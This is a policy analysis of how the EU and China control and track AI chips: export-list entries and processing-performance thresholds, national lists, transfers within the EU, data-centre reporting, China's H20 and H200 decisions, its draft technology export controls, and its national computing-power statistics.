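Summaries of the 2025 update could easily mislead an exporter about AI chips. Cooley's *EU Issues 2025 Update to Dual-Use Control List* (2025) gives field-programmable logic devices as its example of the new controls on advanced computing. These are chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure after manufacture, and an Nvidia GPU is not one of them. Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Revises Dual-Use List* (2025) lists the entry for AI chips, 3A501.a.16, but describes it only as "Integrated circuits".

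In the legal text published in the Official Journal of the European Union, entry 3A501.a.16 covers integrated circuits with one or more digital processing units and a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 6,000. Entry 4A507 covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain at least one such chip. Programmable logic devices come under a different entry, 3A502.i, which applies to boards and equipment above a certain capacity.

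The EU uses essentially the same formula for TPP as the United States and, like Japan, ignores any speed a chip gains by skipping zeros. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, more than two and a half times the EU threshold, so the EU list covers the chip and any server that contains one. An H20, with a TPP of about 2,370, was well below the 2025 threshold. The EU entry has no test for how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, so it also covers the H800, which Japan's May 2025 list leaves out.

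The A100 is harder to classify because the 2025 text contains what looks like a drafting error. A note gives the example of a chip that reaches the threshold of 6,000 with 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. But 300 multiplied by 16 is only 4,800, which is the American threshold. The correct figure would be 375 trillion, as in Japan's 2026 notice. An A100 performs 312 trillion, so it would be on the list under the example but not under the formula. It was probably not covered, because the formula is the definition and the example only illustrates it. Still, anyone exporting a large number of A100s would have been wise to ask the licensing authority first.

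Many AI servers were probably on the list before 2025 because an older entry, 4A003, covers computers whose weighted speed for 64-bit arithmetic exceeds 70 trillion operations per second. This arithmetic matters for scientific simulation but much less for AI. Eight H100s perform about 270 trillion such operations per second, or about 82 trillion with the lower of the regulation's two weightings. But Nvidia sharply reduced 64-bit performance in the newer B300. Eight B300s would reach less than 10 trillion even with the higher weighting, although they are far more powerful for AI. The new entries cover AI servers that 4A003 misses for this reason.

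### The update of November 2026

Delegated Regulation 2026/2288 widened the list again and came into force on 20 November 2026. AEB's *Check your material master* says it expanded the list of integrated circuits under 3A501. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reported in September that the additions included electronic assemblies and chips with one or more digital processing units. Bollhalder's *EU-Dual-Use-Kontrollliste* (2026) also describes new controls on advanced computing circuits and says the EU again went further than the international regimes.

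None of these summaries gives a TPP threshold. The H100 is almost certainly still on the list, because it was far above the old threshold and the change expanded the list. The status of the A100 and H20 is less certain. The new entries might cover chips that the 2025 text left out, so an exporter can't rely on last year's figures for either chip.

South Korea's July 2026 proposal uses the same entry numbers and TPP threshold as the EU's 2025 text. Shared numbers and thresholds make it easier for governments to compare licence files. But the EU's list has since changed, so exporters will need to watch for differences.

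None of these EU rules seems to cover renting out computing power. The 2025 entries for chips and computers do not mention computing services, although, as in Japan, an operator might need a licence to send controlled technical information to a customer abroad. In other cases, the American rule on remote access is more likely than EU law to require a licence.

### National lists and chips below the threshold

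Article 9 of the regulation lets a member state add items to its own list for reasons of public security or human rights. The Commission publishes the national lists so that other members can use them. It published its first compilation on 20 October 2023, according to the University of Liège (2023). The compilation of July 2026 contained lists from Spain, the Netherlands and Finland (Lester (2026), in *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*). The Dutch list mainly covers chipmaking equipment. Finland's covers GPUs, similar AI processors and the computers that contain them.

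Finland's list took effect in September 2024, 14 months before the EU controlled AI chips. It has the same TPP threshold of 6,000 as the EU's 2025 list but also requires a data transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second, so it leaves out the H800, which the EU list covers. The Finnish list can cover chips that calculate with analogue circuits, whereas the EU entry mentions only digital processing units. If both entries cover a chip, the exporter uses the EU one. *Finnish Act on Export Control of Dual-Use Items to be amended*, from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, describes a plan to take items off the national list if the EU now controls them.

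If a German company wants to export an analogue AI chip that is only on Finland's list, Germany does not automatically require a licence. It can require one under Article 10 if the German authority tells the exporter that the chip may be for a use that threatens public security or human rights. *European Commission publishes compilation of national export control lists*, from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, describes the same procedure in Finland, where the ministry tells the exporter that it must apply for a licence. The procedure depends on officials hearing about the sale before the chip leaves.

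The regulation also has a catch-all control for unlisted items that may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, certain military uses in a country under an arms embargo, or use as parts in illegally exported military goods. An authority can tell an exporter that it needs a licence, and an exporter that knows its items are intended for one of these uses must report it.

Some countries also require a licence when the exporter only has grounds for suspicion. A table in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026) shows that Italy, Austria, Sweden and Finland have adopted this stricter rule, while Germany, France and the Netherlands have not. A company in Milan could therefore have to apply for a licence when a company in Munich, given the same facts, would not.

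The EU catch-all, like Japan's, would probably not apply to a Chinese company that wanted unlisted chips to train a commercial chatbot. Finland's ministry has a broader power to require a licence for unlisted goods whose use would seriously endanger public security or Finland's national security, even if that use has nothing to do with weapons.

For Russia, sanctions matter more than the dual-use list. EU law prohibits exports of advanced processors to Russia. It also requires exporters who sell certain sensitive goods, including processors, to buyers in many other countries to include a contract clause forbidding re-export to Russia. These clauses could help an investigator after a chip is diverted, but they don't create an official record of where it is.

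### Free movement inside the Union

Most listed goods can move between member states without a licence. The exceptions are particularly sensitive items, such as stealth and missile technology, listed in Annex IV of the regulation. AI chips do not appear to be on that list.

Suppose a Dutch distributor imports an H100 server from Taiwan. Dutch customs receives an import declaration with a general product code. The distributor sells the server to a German company, which uses it for two years and sells it to a Polish reseller. Neither sale needs a licence. The reseller then applies to the Polish authorities to export the server to Malaysia.

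The Polish licence file would name the reseller and the declared Malaysian end user, but not necessarily the German company or the Dutch distributor. Investigators could find those two by following the invoices, because a company that sells a listed item within the EU must state on the commercial documents that exporting it requires a licence. The company must also keep records of the transfer and show them to its national authority on request. But investigators would need the cooperation of authorities in three countries and of every company in the chain. A dishonest reseller could stop them from tracing the sales by claiming to have lost its paperwork or by going out of business.

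Trade statistics would not help much. Larger companies report their trade with other EU countries to national statistics offices, generally by product code and value. These figures might show an unusual flow of servers from Germany to Poland, but they don't identify individual machines.

A member state can require a licence for a transfer within the EU when the seller or the authority knows that the goods are going on to a country outside the EU, the export would need a licence, and nobody will process the goods on the way. Finland used this option in its 2024 Act. It helps against a seller who openly arranges to route an export through a neighbouring country, but is less useful against a buyer who says that the server will stay in Poland.

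Free movement also makes it hard for a foreign government to treat member states differently. The American AI Diffusion Framework, which BIS says it never enforced, would have put some member states in a more favoured group than others. Chips could have moved from one group to the other without any EU export check.

### What the EU knows about chips inside its territory

The table shows what each of the main existing or planned sources could tell officials about AI chips.

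| Source | Number of AI chips | Holder | Location | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre energy database | No | Owner and operator of the site | Yes | In force |
| Chips Act monitoring | No | No | No | In force; successor planned |
| AI Act documentation | Sometimes, for one training run | Developer, who may not own the chips | Not required | In force |
| Cloud and AI Development Act | Depends on the final law | Depends on the final law | Depends on the final law | Planned |
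| Publicly funded AI factories | Yes | Yes | Yes | Existing programme; larger sites planned |

The energy database is the closest thing the EU has to a list of places where AI chips might be. Under the Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023, data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing power demand, enough for roughly 400 to 500 H100s, must report every year. Their reports include the site's name, location, owner, operator, power capacity, energy use and water use. Operators also report a measure of total server capacity, but they do not have to say how many AI chips they have or which models.

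An official could use the database to decide where to look. A site with a sudden increase in power use may have installed a large AI cluster or ordinary servers for banking or video, and the energy figures alone can't show which. In a data centre that rents space to other companies, the operator might not own any of the chips. Sites that exclusively serve defence or civil protection are exempt, and smaller sites fall below the threshold. The public sees only aggregated figures, because the Commission and the member states must keep the data for individual sites confidential.

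Adding the number and type of AI chips to the yearly report would be a fairly small change for operators, who need an inventory anyway. It would give governments a rough count by site, though the report would still miss a chip that arrived in June and left in December. The database exists to improve energy efficiency, so the Commission might need a new legal basis to use it for security.

The Chips Act of 2023 is of limited use for tracking AI chips because it aims to strengthen chip manufacturing in Europe and prevent shortages like those that stopped car factories during the pandemic. The Commission and the member states map the supply chain and watch for warning signs, such as sudden changes in demand or disruptions at suppliers. In normal times they rely heavily on information that companies volunteer. If the Council declares a supply crisis, the Commission can require companies to disclose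 information such as their production capacity.

This monitoring could show that European buyers were short of AI chips or depended on one foreign supplier, but it does not track finished GPUs to their owners. The Commission planned to propose a successor to the Chips Act, often called Chips Act 2.0, in 2026. It could include a duty to report AI chip sales, but that would go well beyond the original aim of preventing shortages.

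Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose AI models must document how much computation they used for training. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose *systemic risk*, and its developer must notify the Commission. A cluster of 10,000 B200s running at 40% of its maximum 16-bit speed could perform that many operations in about 13 days. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

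In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested two ways to estimate the amount of computation. One is based on the design of the model and the amount of training data. The other multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' maximum speed and the share of that speed they achieved. A developer using the second method has to work out how many chips it used, so the Commission could learn the size of the cluster by asking for the calculation.

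Even so, like South Korea's AI Basic Act, the AI Act tracks models rather than hardware. It can therefore cover a model trained outside the EU but miss a European data centre that only rents out its GPUs. Two developers could also use the same chips one after the other, so adding up their figures would count those chips twice.

The planned Cloud and AI Development Act would deal with the infrastructure more directly. In April 2025, the Commission said it wanted to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, partly by making permits easier to get. It planned to propose the law in 2026. The EU could offer faster permits to companies that agree to report their AI chips, much as Japan could attach conditions to its subsidies. However, EU laws of this kind often take more than a year to pass, so neither this law nor a new Chips Act is likely to produce useful records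 soon.

The best information is about chips in computers partly paid for with public money. EuroHPC, a partnership between the EU, European countries and private companies, buys supercomputers and supports *AI factories*, which give researchers and start-ups access to computing power. JUPITER, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Jülich, Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia processors. Officials can find the number, owner and location of chips in these publicly funded computers from purchase contracts and asset records, as their counterparts in Japan and South Korea can.

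The Commission also wants to support up to five *AI gigafactories*, each with around 100,000 advanced AI processors. Together, five would hold about 20 times as many as JUPITER. If the EU required serial numbers and regular updates in the funding agreements, it could have good records of about half a million chips without a general registration law. It would still know little about chips that companies such as Microsoft or Amazon installed in Europe with their own money.

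### What would a Union-wide register require?

The EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. They also allow a government to withhold information if it believes disclosure would harm its essential security interests. A member state could therefore refuse to tell the Commission which chips its armed forces or intelligence services use. Any realistic EU register would have to exempt such chips, and governments might disagree about how far to extend the exemption to their private contractors.

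This does not prevent the EU from regulating commercial chips, and it has already done something similar for guns. The Firearms Directive requires each member state to keep a computerised record of civilian firearms, including the make, model and serial number of each one and the names of its supplier and holder. National authorities exchange information about transfers between countries. The Czech Republic challenged a 2017 amendment that tightened the directive, partly on the grounds that the EU lacked the power to adopt it, but the Court of Justice dismissed the case in 2019.

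A chip register could follow the same model. An EU law would set a common format for the records, which would include each chip's serial number, holder and location. Each member state would keep the records for its own territory. When the German company in the earlier example sold its server, it would notify the German register, and the Polish reseller would confirm to the Polish register that it had arrived. If the reseller later applied for an export licence, the Polish authorities could see the server's history without asking for old invoices.

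The comparison with guns has limits. Many European countries had registered firearms for decades, while an AI register would have to begin with chips that are already installed. A large data centre also replaces faulty GPUs regularly, so its entries would change much more often than a gun owner's. The internal market gives the EU a strong reason to harmonise rules that differ between countries, but few if any member states have rules on registering AI chips. The Commission would probably have to argue that member states were likely to write their own rules and that the differences would obstruct trade.

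Someone would also have to check the entries. National officials could inspect data centres, but small countries may have few people who can tell one GPU server from another. A shared EU team could help them if governments let it into sensitive buildings. Companies would want strict limits on who could see the combined register.

A less ambitious option is to amend Regulation 2021/821 to require exporters to include serial numbers in their records and sellers to report transfers of AI chips between member states. This would build on documents companies already keep and cover the sales within the EU that are hardest to follow today. It would miss chips that never changed hands or left their country.

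The Commission has begun to evaluate the regulation, according to its *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence*. MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026) reports that the Commission wants to know whether changes are needed to deal with new security threats and how to reduce the burden on businesses. The consultation was due to close on 15 October 2026. New reporting duties for AI chips would help deal with security threats but would give businesses more work. The extra work would be fairly small for a company that already tracks its servers by serial number, but much greater for a small reseller of used equipment.

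## How does China decide which AI chips may enter or leave?

China controls imports of Nvidia chips mostly through unpublished government instructions and approvals. Its export laws are published and detailed, but they apply more clearly to the technology for designing chips and running large clusters than to finished chips such as Huawei's Ascend series.

### The H20 and the alleged backdoors

In mid-July 2025, Nvidia said it expected to resume sales of the H20 to China because the US government had promised to grant the licences. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" (hidden ways to access or control the chip) in the H20 and to supply supporting documents.

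The CAC gave two reasons for concern in its public notice of the meeting. American lawmakers had called for location tracking on exported chips, as the Chip Security Act would require. American AI experts had also said that the technology for tracking Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The notice gave no technical evidence that the H20 had either function.

China's objection to chips that report their location has some merit even without that evidence. A chip that answers signals from a foreign server could help a foreign government find China's largest data centres. If the same connection could carry a shutdown command, that government could disable Chinese computers in a crisis. A commentary in People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, said Nvidia had to offer convincing proof of security to regain the trust of Chinese users.

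Nvidia immediately denied that its chips had backdoors. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a blog post that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent weakness for hackers to exploit. He contrasted it with software for finding or wiping a lost phone, which the phone's owner chooses to use and controls.

Nobody has publicly shown that the H20 has a backdoor, and Nvidia would have a lot to lose if someone found one. But a company can't easily prove that a chip with tens of billions of transistors has no hidden functions. Nvidia's denial also doesn't rule out location checks, which could use ordinary security features the chips already have. Data-centre operators, for example, decide whether to install the software for Nvidia's own monitoring service. Beijing would probably find a check that Washington required and controlled much harder to accept than this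 optional software.

Security was probably not Beijing's only concern. In 2026, China began to admit the H200, which belongs to the same generation of Nvidia chips as the H20. If officials had found a serious flaw in the H20's design, they would have had reason to suspect the H200 too.

### Unpublished instructions

In August 2025, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government or national security work. In September, the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had designed for China.

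Chinese regulators often give such instructions privately, a practice known as *window guidance*. Companies usually comply because they depend on the same officials for other approvals. The government can tighten or relax the guidance without amending a law, but outsiders have to rely on leaks to learn its contents.

Customs officers at major ports began checking chip shipments closely in October, according to the Financial Times. They first checked that companies had stopped ordering Nvidia's China-specific chips, and later extended the checks to other advanced chips, including smuggled ones.

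In November 2025, Reuters reported that new data centres with any state funding had to use Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide case by case on projects that were further along. The Washington think tank FDD (2025) thought the ban showed both confidence in Chinese chips and the limits on what China could do, since the ban avoided undermining earlier investments. To enforce the ban, officials would need to know which chips each state-funded site had and how far along construction was.

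### Two governments approve the H200

The United States opened a route for H200 sales in January 2026, when BIS agreed to consider licence applications individually for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, but the B200's TPP of about 36,000 is too high. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20, and says analysts generally consider it better than Huawei's Ascend chips in software and in connecting large clusters.

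The rule in the Federal Register (2026) attaches several conditions to a licence:

- **Volume.** Shipments of a product to China and Macau may total no more than 50% of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- **Customers.** The recipient must screen its own customers so that unauthorised parties cannot use the chips remotely.
- **Testing.** A qualified independent laboratory must review every shipment before it leaves the United States.

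Most of these chips come from Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States for testing before going on to China. The US government charges a 25% tariff on them when they arrive.

China set its own limits on chips that Washington was willing to sell. In January 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese customs had told agents the H200 could not enter the country. Later that month, Reuters reported that China had approved some purchases, with conditions that officials were still working out. But in July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

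American licences do not seem to have been the only obstacle to H200 deliveries. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that more Chinese buyers had obtained licences but deliveries were still negligible. Kessler had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

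Beijing was also easing its position in July. Officials had told companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Each company had to say how many it wanted and why. The total might be below 200,000. Analysts cited in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) said Beijing wanted to relieve a temporary shortage of chips for training AI models but still aimed for self-sufficiency.

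ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries of Nvidia H200 chips in August, under import licences that China granted case by case. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, the US allows each company up to 100,000 chips, but most must stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* says that these chips have to stay in Hong Kong, and that Hong Kong doesn't have enough electricity to run them. At roughly a megawatt per 1,000 chips, one company's full allowance would need about 100 megawatts.

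| Chinese measure | Source | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summons over the H20, July 2025 | Published CAC notice | No published finding appears to have followed |
| Guidance against the H20 and RTX Pro 6000D, August–September 2025 | Press reports | Current scope unclear |
| Customs checks on advanced chips, October 2025 | Press reports | Current intensity unclear |
| Bar on foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres, November 2025 | Press reports | No published text; apparently still policy |
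| Limited H200 purchases, 2026 | Press reports | Apparently still case by case |

### What can officials learn from purchase approvals?

The approvals should give the Chinese government a fairly good list of the companies that lawfully import H200s, because each company has to identify itself, state a quantity and explain what it needs the chips for. Officials can compare these requests with one another and with deliveries. BIS learns less from ordinary sales in Japan or Germany, because those sales don't require an American licence.

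The requests are a less reliable measure of how many chips a company needs or already has. A company has a reason to ask for too many if it expects officials to cut its request, and a reason not to mention any smuggled chips it already holds. An approval for 100,000 chips also doesn't show that 100,000 have arrived. Two full American allowances of that size would together exceed the total that Beijing was reportedly considering.

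The approvals also don't necessarily show where the chips are. The press reports mention quantities and reasons, but not serial numbers or data-centre addresses. A company could use the chips at several sites or move them later. Officials would need regular reports from the holder, or information from China's separate monitoring of computing power, to keep track of them.

The approvals would also miss most older foreign chips. Dealers in mainland China have openly sold restricted Nvidia servers to other Chinese organisations, and these sales don't need a new import licence. Chips that Chinese companies rent in Japan or Malaysia don't enter China. The government could ask applicants for a full inventory of their foreign chips before approving more, but there is no public evidence that it does.

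### China's export-control laws

The Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers dual-use, military and nuclear items, including related technology and services. The Ministry of Commerce handles most dual-use licences. An exporter of a listed item must submit documents about the end user and the intended use. The end user must promise not to change that use or pass the item to anyone else without permission.

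The law also includes a catch-all control for unlisted items that the exporter knows, or should know, may endanger China's national security or help someone make weapons of mass destruction or commit terrorism. In October 2025, the ministry, 商务部 (2025), cited this power in a notice on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. The notice required exporters to get a licence for unlisted goods, technology or services that they knew would help rare-earth mining or processing abroad. China can therefore use a catch-all control for industrial policy as well as weapons control.

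A regulation on dual-use items has set the detailed rules since 1 December 2024, when China also introduced a single dual-use control list. The commerce ministry and customs publish an annual licensing catalogue, and 商务部's *公布2026年度《两用物项和技术进出口许可证管理目录》* (2025) put the current edition into force on 1 January 2026. It has about 70 more items than the 2025 edition, according to China Briefing's *Dual-Use Items & Technology Import/Export License Catalogue* (2026).

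The regulation lets the ministry keep two lists of foreign organisations, a control list and a watch list. Exporters generally may not sell dual-use items to organisations on the control list. The ministry uses the watch list when it cannot verify the end user or end use. The law firm Han Kun (2026) describes an announcement that put 20 organisations on the watch list for this reason. Exporters can still supply them, but need an individual licence rather than a general one. This gives foreign buyers an incentive to cooperate with Chinese checks. The United States has a similar Unverified List for foreign companies that BIS could not verify through its own checks.

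These restrictions also apply outside China. When the ministry added ten American organisations to the control list, it prohibited people and companies in any country from transferring Chinese-origin dual-use items to them, according to ChemRadar's *Dual-Use Exports to the U.S. Further Restricted*. A distributor in Singapore could therefore break Chinese law by selling such an item to one of these organisations, even if it had bought the item legally.

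Article 49 of the regulation also lets the ministry control certain goods made abroad with Chinese components or technology, much like the American foreign direct product rule. According to the newsletter Geopolitechs, China first used this power in practice in its rare-earth rules of October 2025. China suspended those rules a month later under a trade truce with the United States, initially until 10 November 2026. The ministry could still use Article 49 for other products. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the EU have no comparable power over foreign-made AI servers.

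### The draft of 16 October 2026

China controls technology exports through a separate catalogue, which lists technologies that are banned from export and others that need a licence. Companies can freely export technologies outside the catalogue but must register the contracts, according to a ministry statement in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*. The July 2025 revision dealt with battery manufacturing, as CSET's translation of the catalogue shows.

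On 16 October 2026, the government proposed export controls on 40 more technologies, 23 of them for AI. The AI technologies include those for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would ban exports of 14 of the 40 technologies and require licences for the other 26, the state news agency Xinhua (2026) reported. The public could comment until 15 November, and the final version does not seem to have appeared by early December.

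The cluster controls apply to systems with more than 10,000 accelerator cards, according to the Chinese magazine South Reviews (2026). They cover technology for connecting the cards at high speed, scheduling communication between them, combining different types of chips and continuing a training run when some hardware fails. A Chinese company would need a licence to give a foreign customer the source code for managing such a cluster. It would also need one to export a complete plan for a data centre of that size, including its hardware and software, according to the magazine.

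A threshold based on the number of cards is easy to understand but crude, because a cluster of 11,000 old cards would exceed it while one of 9,000 much faster cards would not. American rules avoid this problem by adding up the chips' processing performance.

The draft also restricts technology for designing AI chips with 2.5-dimensional and 3-dimensional structures, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Manufacturers build these structures by placing several pieces of silicon side by side or stacking them. South Reviews says the controls apply to advanced designs, such as those for manufacturing processes of 14 nanometres or below. Huawei could therefore need a licence to sell or license its Ascend designs to a foreign chipmaker.

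Although the new entries are still a draft, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement. The notice from the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology, 商务部 (2026), includes deals that had begun but were not complete. It names three situations in which a company must register:

1. It transfers ownership of the technology to someone abroad.
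2. It licenses technology from China for use abroad.
3. The technology's owner, or whoever controls it, changes to a foreign party.

The ministry can also require registration in other cases. The third situation would cover some foreign takeovers. South Reviews connects the tighter rules with Manus, an AI company that moved from China to Singapore and agreed to a takeover by Meta. Chinese authorities blocked the takeover in April 2026.

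The exporter registers on the ministry's online platform before the transfer. It must identify itself and the recipient, and state the destination, the technology, its purpose and the expected price. Companies decide whether their technology is on the list. If a Shenzhen company licensed cluster-management software to a Saudi data centre, for example, the ministry would learn who was buying it and why, but the company wouldn't have to list the chips in its notice.

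Once the catalogue is final, Chinese companies that build and run their own data centres abroad could get licences almost automatically, according to a spokesperson in the ministry's answers to reporters (2026). The ministry would be unlikely to stop many of these projects, but the applications could help it list the large clusters that Chinese companies operate abroad.

### Could China control sales of Huawei's Ascend chips?

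Under the October draft, a company would not need a licence merely to sell finished Ascend chips abroad. The ministry's spokesperson said that the draft does not cover products made with the listed technologies, and South Reviews reads it the same way. The draft does cover some key equipment for making solar panels, which suggests that the government deliberately left out AI chips.

The dual-use list is a more likely basis for such a control. Unlike the lists in the United States, Japan and the EU, it does not seem to have an entry for AI chips based on their processing performance. But China has required licences for some high-performance computers since 2015, so an exporter of a large Ascend system would need to check whether the current list covers it, even if its chips are unlisted. The catch-all control could also apply if the exporter knew of a use that threatened China's security.

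In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to deploy 3,000 Ascend processors, but the government soon withdrew the statement. If Huawei made such a sale now, the October draft would not cover the hardware, and the cluster would be well below the 10,000-card threshold. Chinese customs would receive an export declaration, and Huawei would have sales records. Unless another control applied, the Ministry of Commerce might not need to approve the buyer.

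The buyer might have more to fear from the US government. In May 2025, BIS warned that using certain Huawei Ascend chips could violate US rules because the chips had probably been designed or made with US technology. This gives foreign customers a reason not to disclose that they own them, which would make a public count less reliable.

China could learn much more about where its exported AI chips go by adding them to its dual-use list. Huawei would then have to submit evidence of the end user and end use, and foreign customers would need permission to resell the chips. The government already has the legal means to do this, but it would make Ascend chips harder to sell abroad, where they compete with Nvidia's.

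## How does China count the computing power inside its borders?

In 2025 the Chinese government asked data-centre operators how many AI chips they had. None of the other four governments seems to have asked this nationwide. But China publishes totals of computing speed, not chip counts. Officials collect these figures to plan new data centres and find customers for idle ones, so they have had little reason to track individual chips.

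### From regional hubs to a national network

China's biggest users of computing power are in the east, while much of its cheap land and renewable electricity is in the west. In February 2022 the government started work on eight national computing hubs and ten data-centre clusters, according to Global Times. The programme, "East Data, West Computing", aims to send suitable work to data centres in the west. A December 2023 plan called for a national computing power network and set a target of placing more than 60% of new computing power in the hubs (Xinhua, *China accelerates building of national computing power network*, 2023).

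The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) leads most of the counting. Its *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, from October 2023, set national targets for 2025. In May 2025, the ministry published an action plan for interconnecting computing power, *算力互联互通行动计划*. The ministry aimed to connect the "public" computing resources of the country's leading computing companies by 2026, and those of nearly all providers by 2028. "Public" seems to mean computing power that private or state-owned providers offer to outside customers.

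The ministry's explanation of the plan lists the problems it wants to solve: low utilisation, a mismatch between supply and demand, and the difficulty of combining different types of hardware in different places. The list does not include smuggling or export controls. The ministry wants computing power to be as easy to use as water or electricity.

The network has one national node, with regional and industry nodes connected to it. Seventeen provinces have approval to build regional nodes, according to 孙 (2026), *我省入选国家算力互联互通区域节点*. In November 2026 MIIT chose 38 industry nodes from 245 applicant consortia (朱 and 李 (2026), *国家算力互联互通“1+M+N”行业节点培育名单公布*). One of them, run by a company in Xiong'an, near Beijing, already connects 54 pools of computing resources in 20 provinces, according to 米 (2026), *河北3个行业节点入选！首批国家算力互联互通行业节点创建培育名单发布*.

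### How many chips are in 2,185 EFLOPS?

China measures its national computing power in EFLOPS, or quintillions (10¹⁸) of calculations per second. At the end of June 2026, it had 2,185 EFLOPS of "intelligent computing power", its term for computing suited to AI, according to *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (周 and 唐, 2026). That figure, which is for 16-bit calculations (FP16), was 177% higher than a year earlier.

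To turn it into a number of chips, suppose that every chip is an Nvidia H100 and that officials used its maximum speed for ordinary 16-bit calculations, about 990 trillion per second:

**(2,185 × 10¹⁸) ÷ (990 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 million chips**

The first assumption is certainly wrong, because China has a mixture of Chinese chips, older Nvidia chips and the slower models that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The table shows how much the answer depends on the type of chip.

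| If every chip were a... | 16-bit speed (trillion per second) | Chips needed for 2,185 EFLOPS |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 14.8 million |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 7.0 million |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 800 | 2.7 million |
| Nvidia H100 | 990 | 2.2 million |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 1.0 million |

The number of chips could also be lower if operators reported the zero-skipping speed that Nvidia often advertises, which is twice the ordinary speed. If every operator did so, the H100 estimate would fall to 1.1 million.

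Figures from different years may not be comparable either. At the end of 2024 China reported 280 EFLOPS in total, of which 90 were intelligent computing power, according to 环球网's *互联互通推动算力随需获取* (2025). The growth rate for June 2026 implies about 790 EFLOPS of intelligent computing power in June 2025, nearly nine times as much six months later. China is unlikely to have installed chips that quickly, so the older figure was probably for 32-bit calculations. An A100 performs 16 times as many 16-bit calculations per second as ordinary 32-bit ones, so a switch to counting 16-bit calculations could explain the jump.

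Even a single plan can mix units. Shenzhen's *深圳市算力基础设施高质量发展行动计划（2024-2025）* sets targets in 32-bit calculations for general computing, 16-bit for AI and 64-bit for supercomputers, so the sum of the three would have no clear meaning.

The total also depends on what is counted. In its white paper *中国算力发展指数白皮书(2023年)* (2023), the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, put the 2022 total at 180 EFLOPS by counting computing facilities and at 302 EFLOPS by counting the servers that manufacturers had shipped over six years. The second method presumably includes machines in offices and small server rooms, along with some that their owners have since retired.

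One published figure does give a rough count of chips. *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (古 and 杨, 2026) reports that China has 52 AI computing facilities with more than 10,000 accelerator cards each, so together they must have at least 520,000 cards. This minimum is lower than every estimate in the table, so it doesn't help to choose between them.

### What operators tell the government

Officials have better information than they publish. MIIT ran the 2025 survey with the state planning agency and the National Data Administration, and collected data as of midnight on 31 March. Shanghai's notice of the survey (2025) asked telecoms, data-centre and cloud companies about facilities they had built, were building or planned to build, including the number of chips and the share made in China. If the companies answered honestly, officials would not need to estimate the number of chips from EFLOPS. The government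 does not appear to have published a national chip total from the survey.

MIIT also keeps a list of sites. For its 2024 survey, Shanghai's industry commission told companies to enter every computing centre with more than 100 standard racks in the registration system of the China Computing Platform (上海市经济信息化委, 2025). A standard rack is counted as 2.5 kilowatts, so the threshold is 250 kilowatts, enough for perhaps 200 to 250 H100s. The threshold for the EU's data-centre energy database is twice as high, at 500 kilowatts.

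Surveys go out of date quickly, and MIIT is now automating the count. In January 2026 it ordered automated monitoring of computing resources, with checks on data quality, in all 31 provinces and at key computing companies by the end of the year, according to *工业和信息化部:全面开展算力态势感知自动化监测工作* (王 and 孙, 2026).

Gao Wen, who heads Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state research institute in Shenzhen, said in July that 70% of the country's computing resources were already in a single database that updates in real time. The National Data Administration uses it to see the operating status of each computing centre, according to IT之家's *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%* (2026). It is unclear from Gao's remark whether the 70% is a share of all the chips in China or only of those the government already knew about.

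Much of this monitoring is about unused capacity. In June 2026 operators had filled 71.4% of their rack space, but this figure does not measure how heavily the chips are used. CAICT found in *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告(2025年)* (2025) that use varied widely between AI computing centres, and that those led by local governments or state-owned companies had particular room for improvement.

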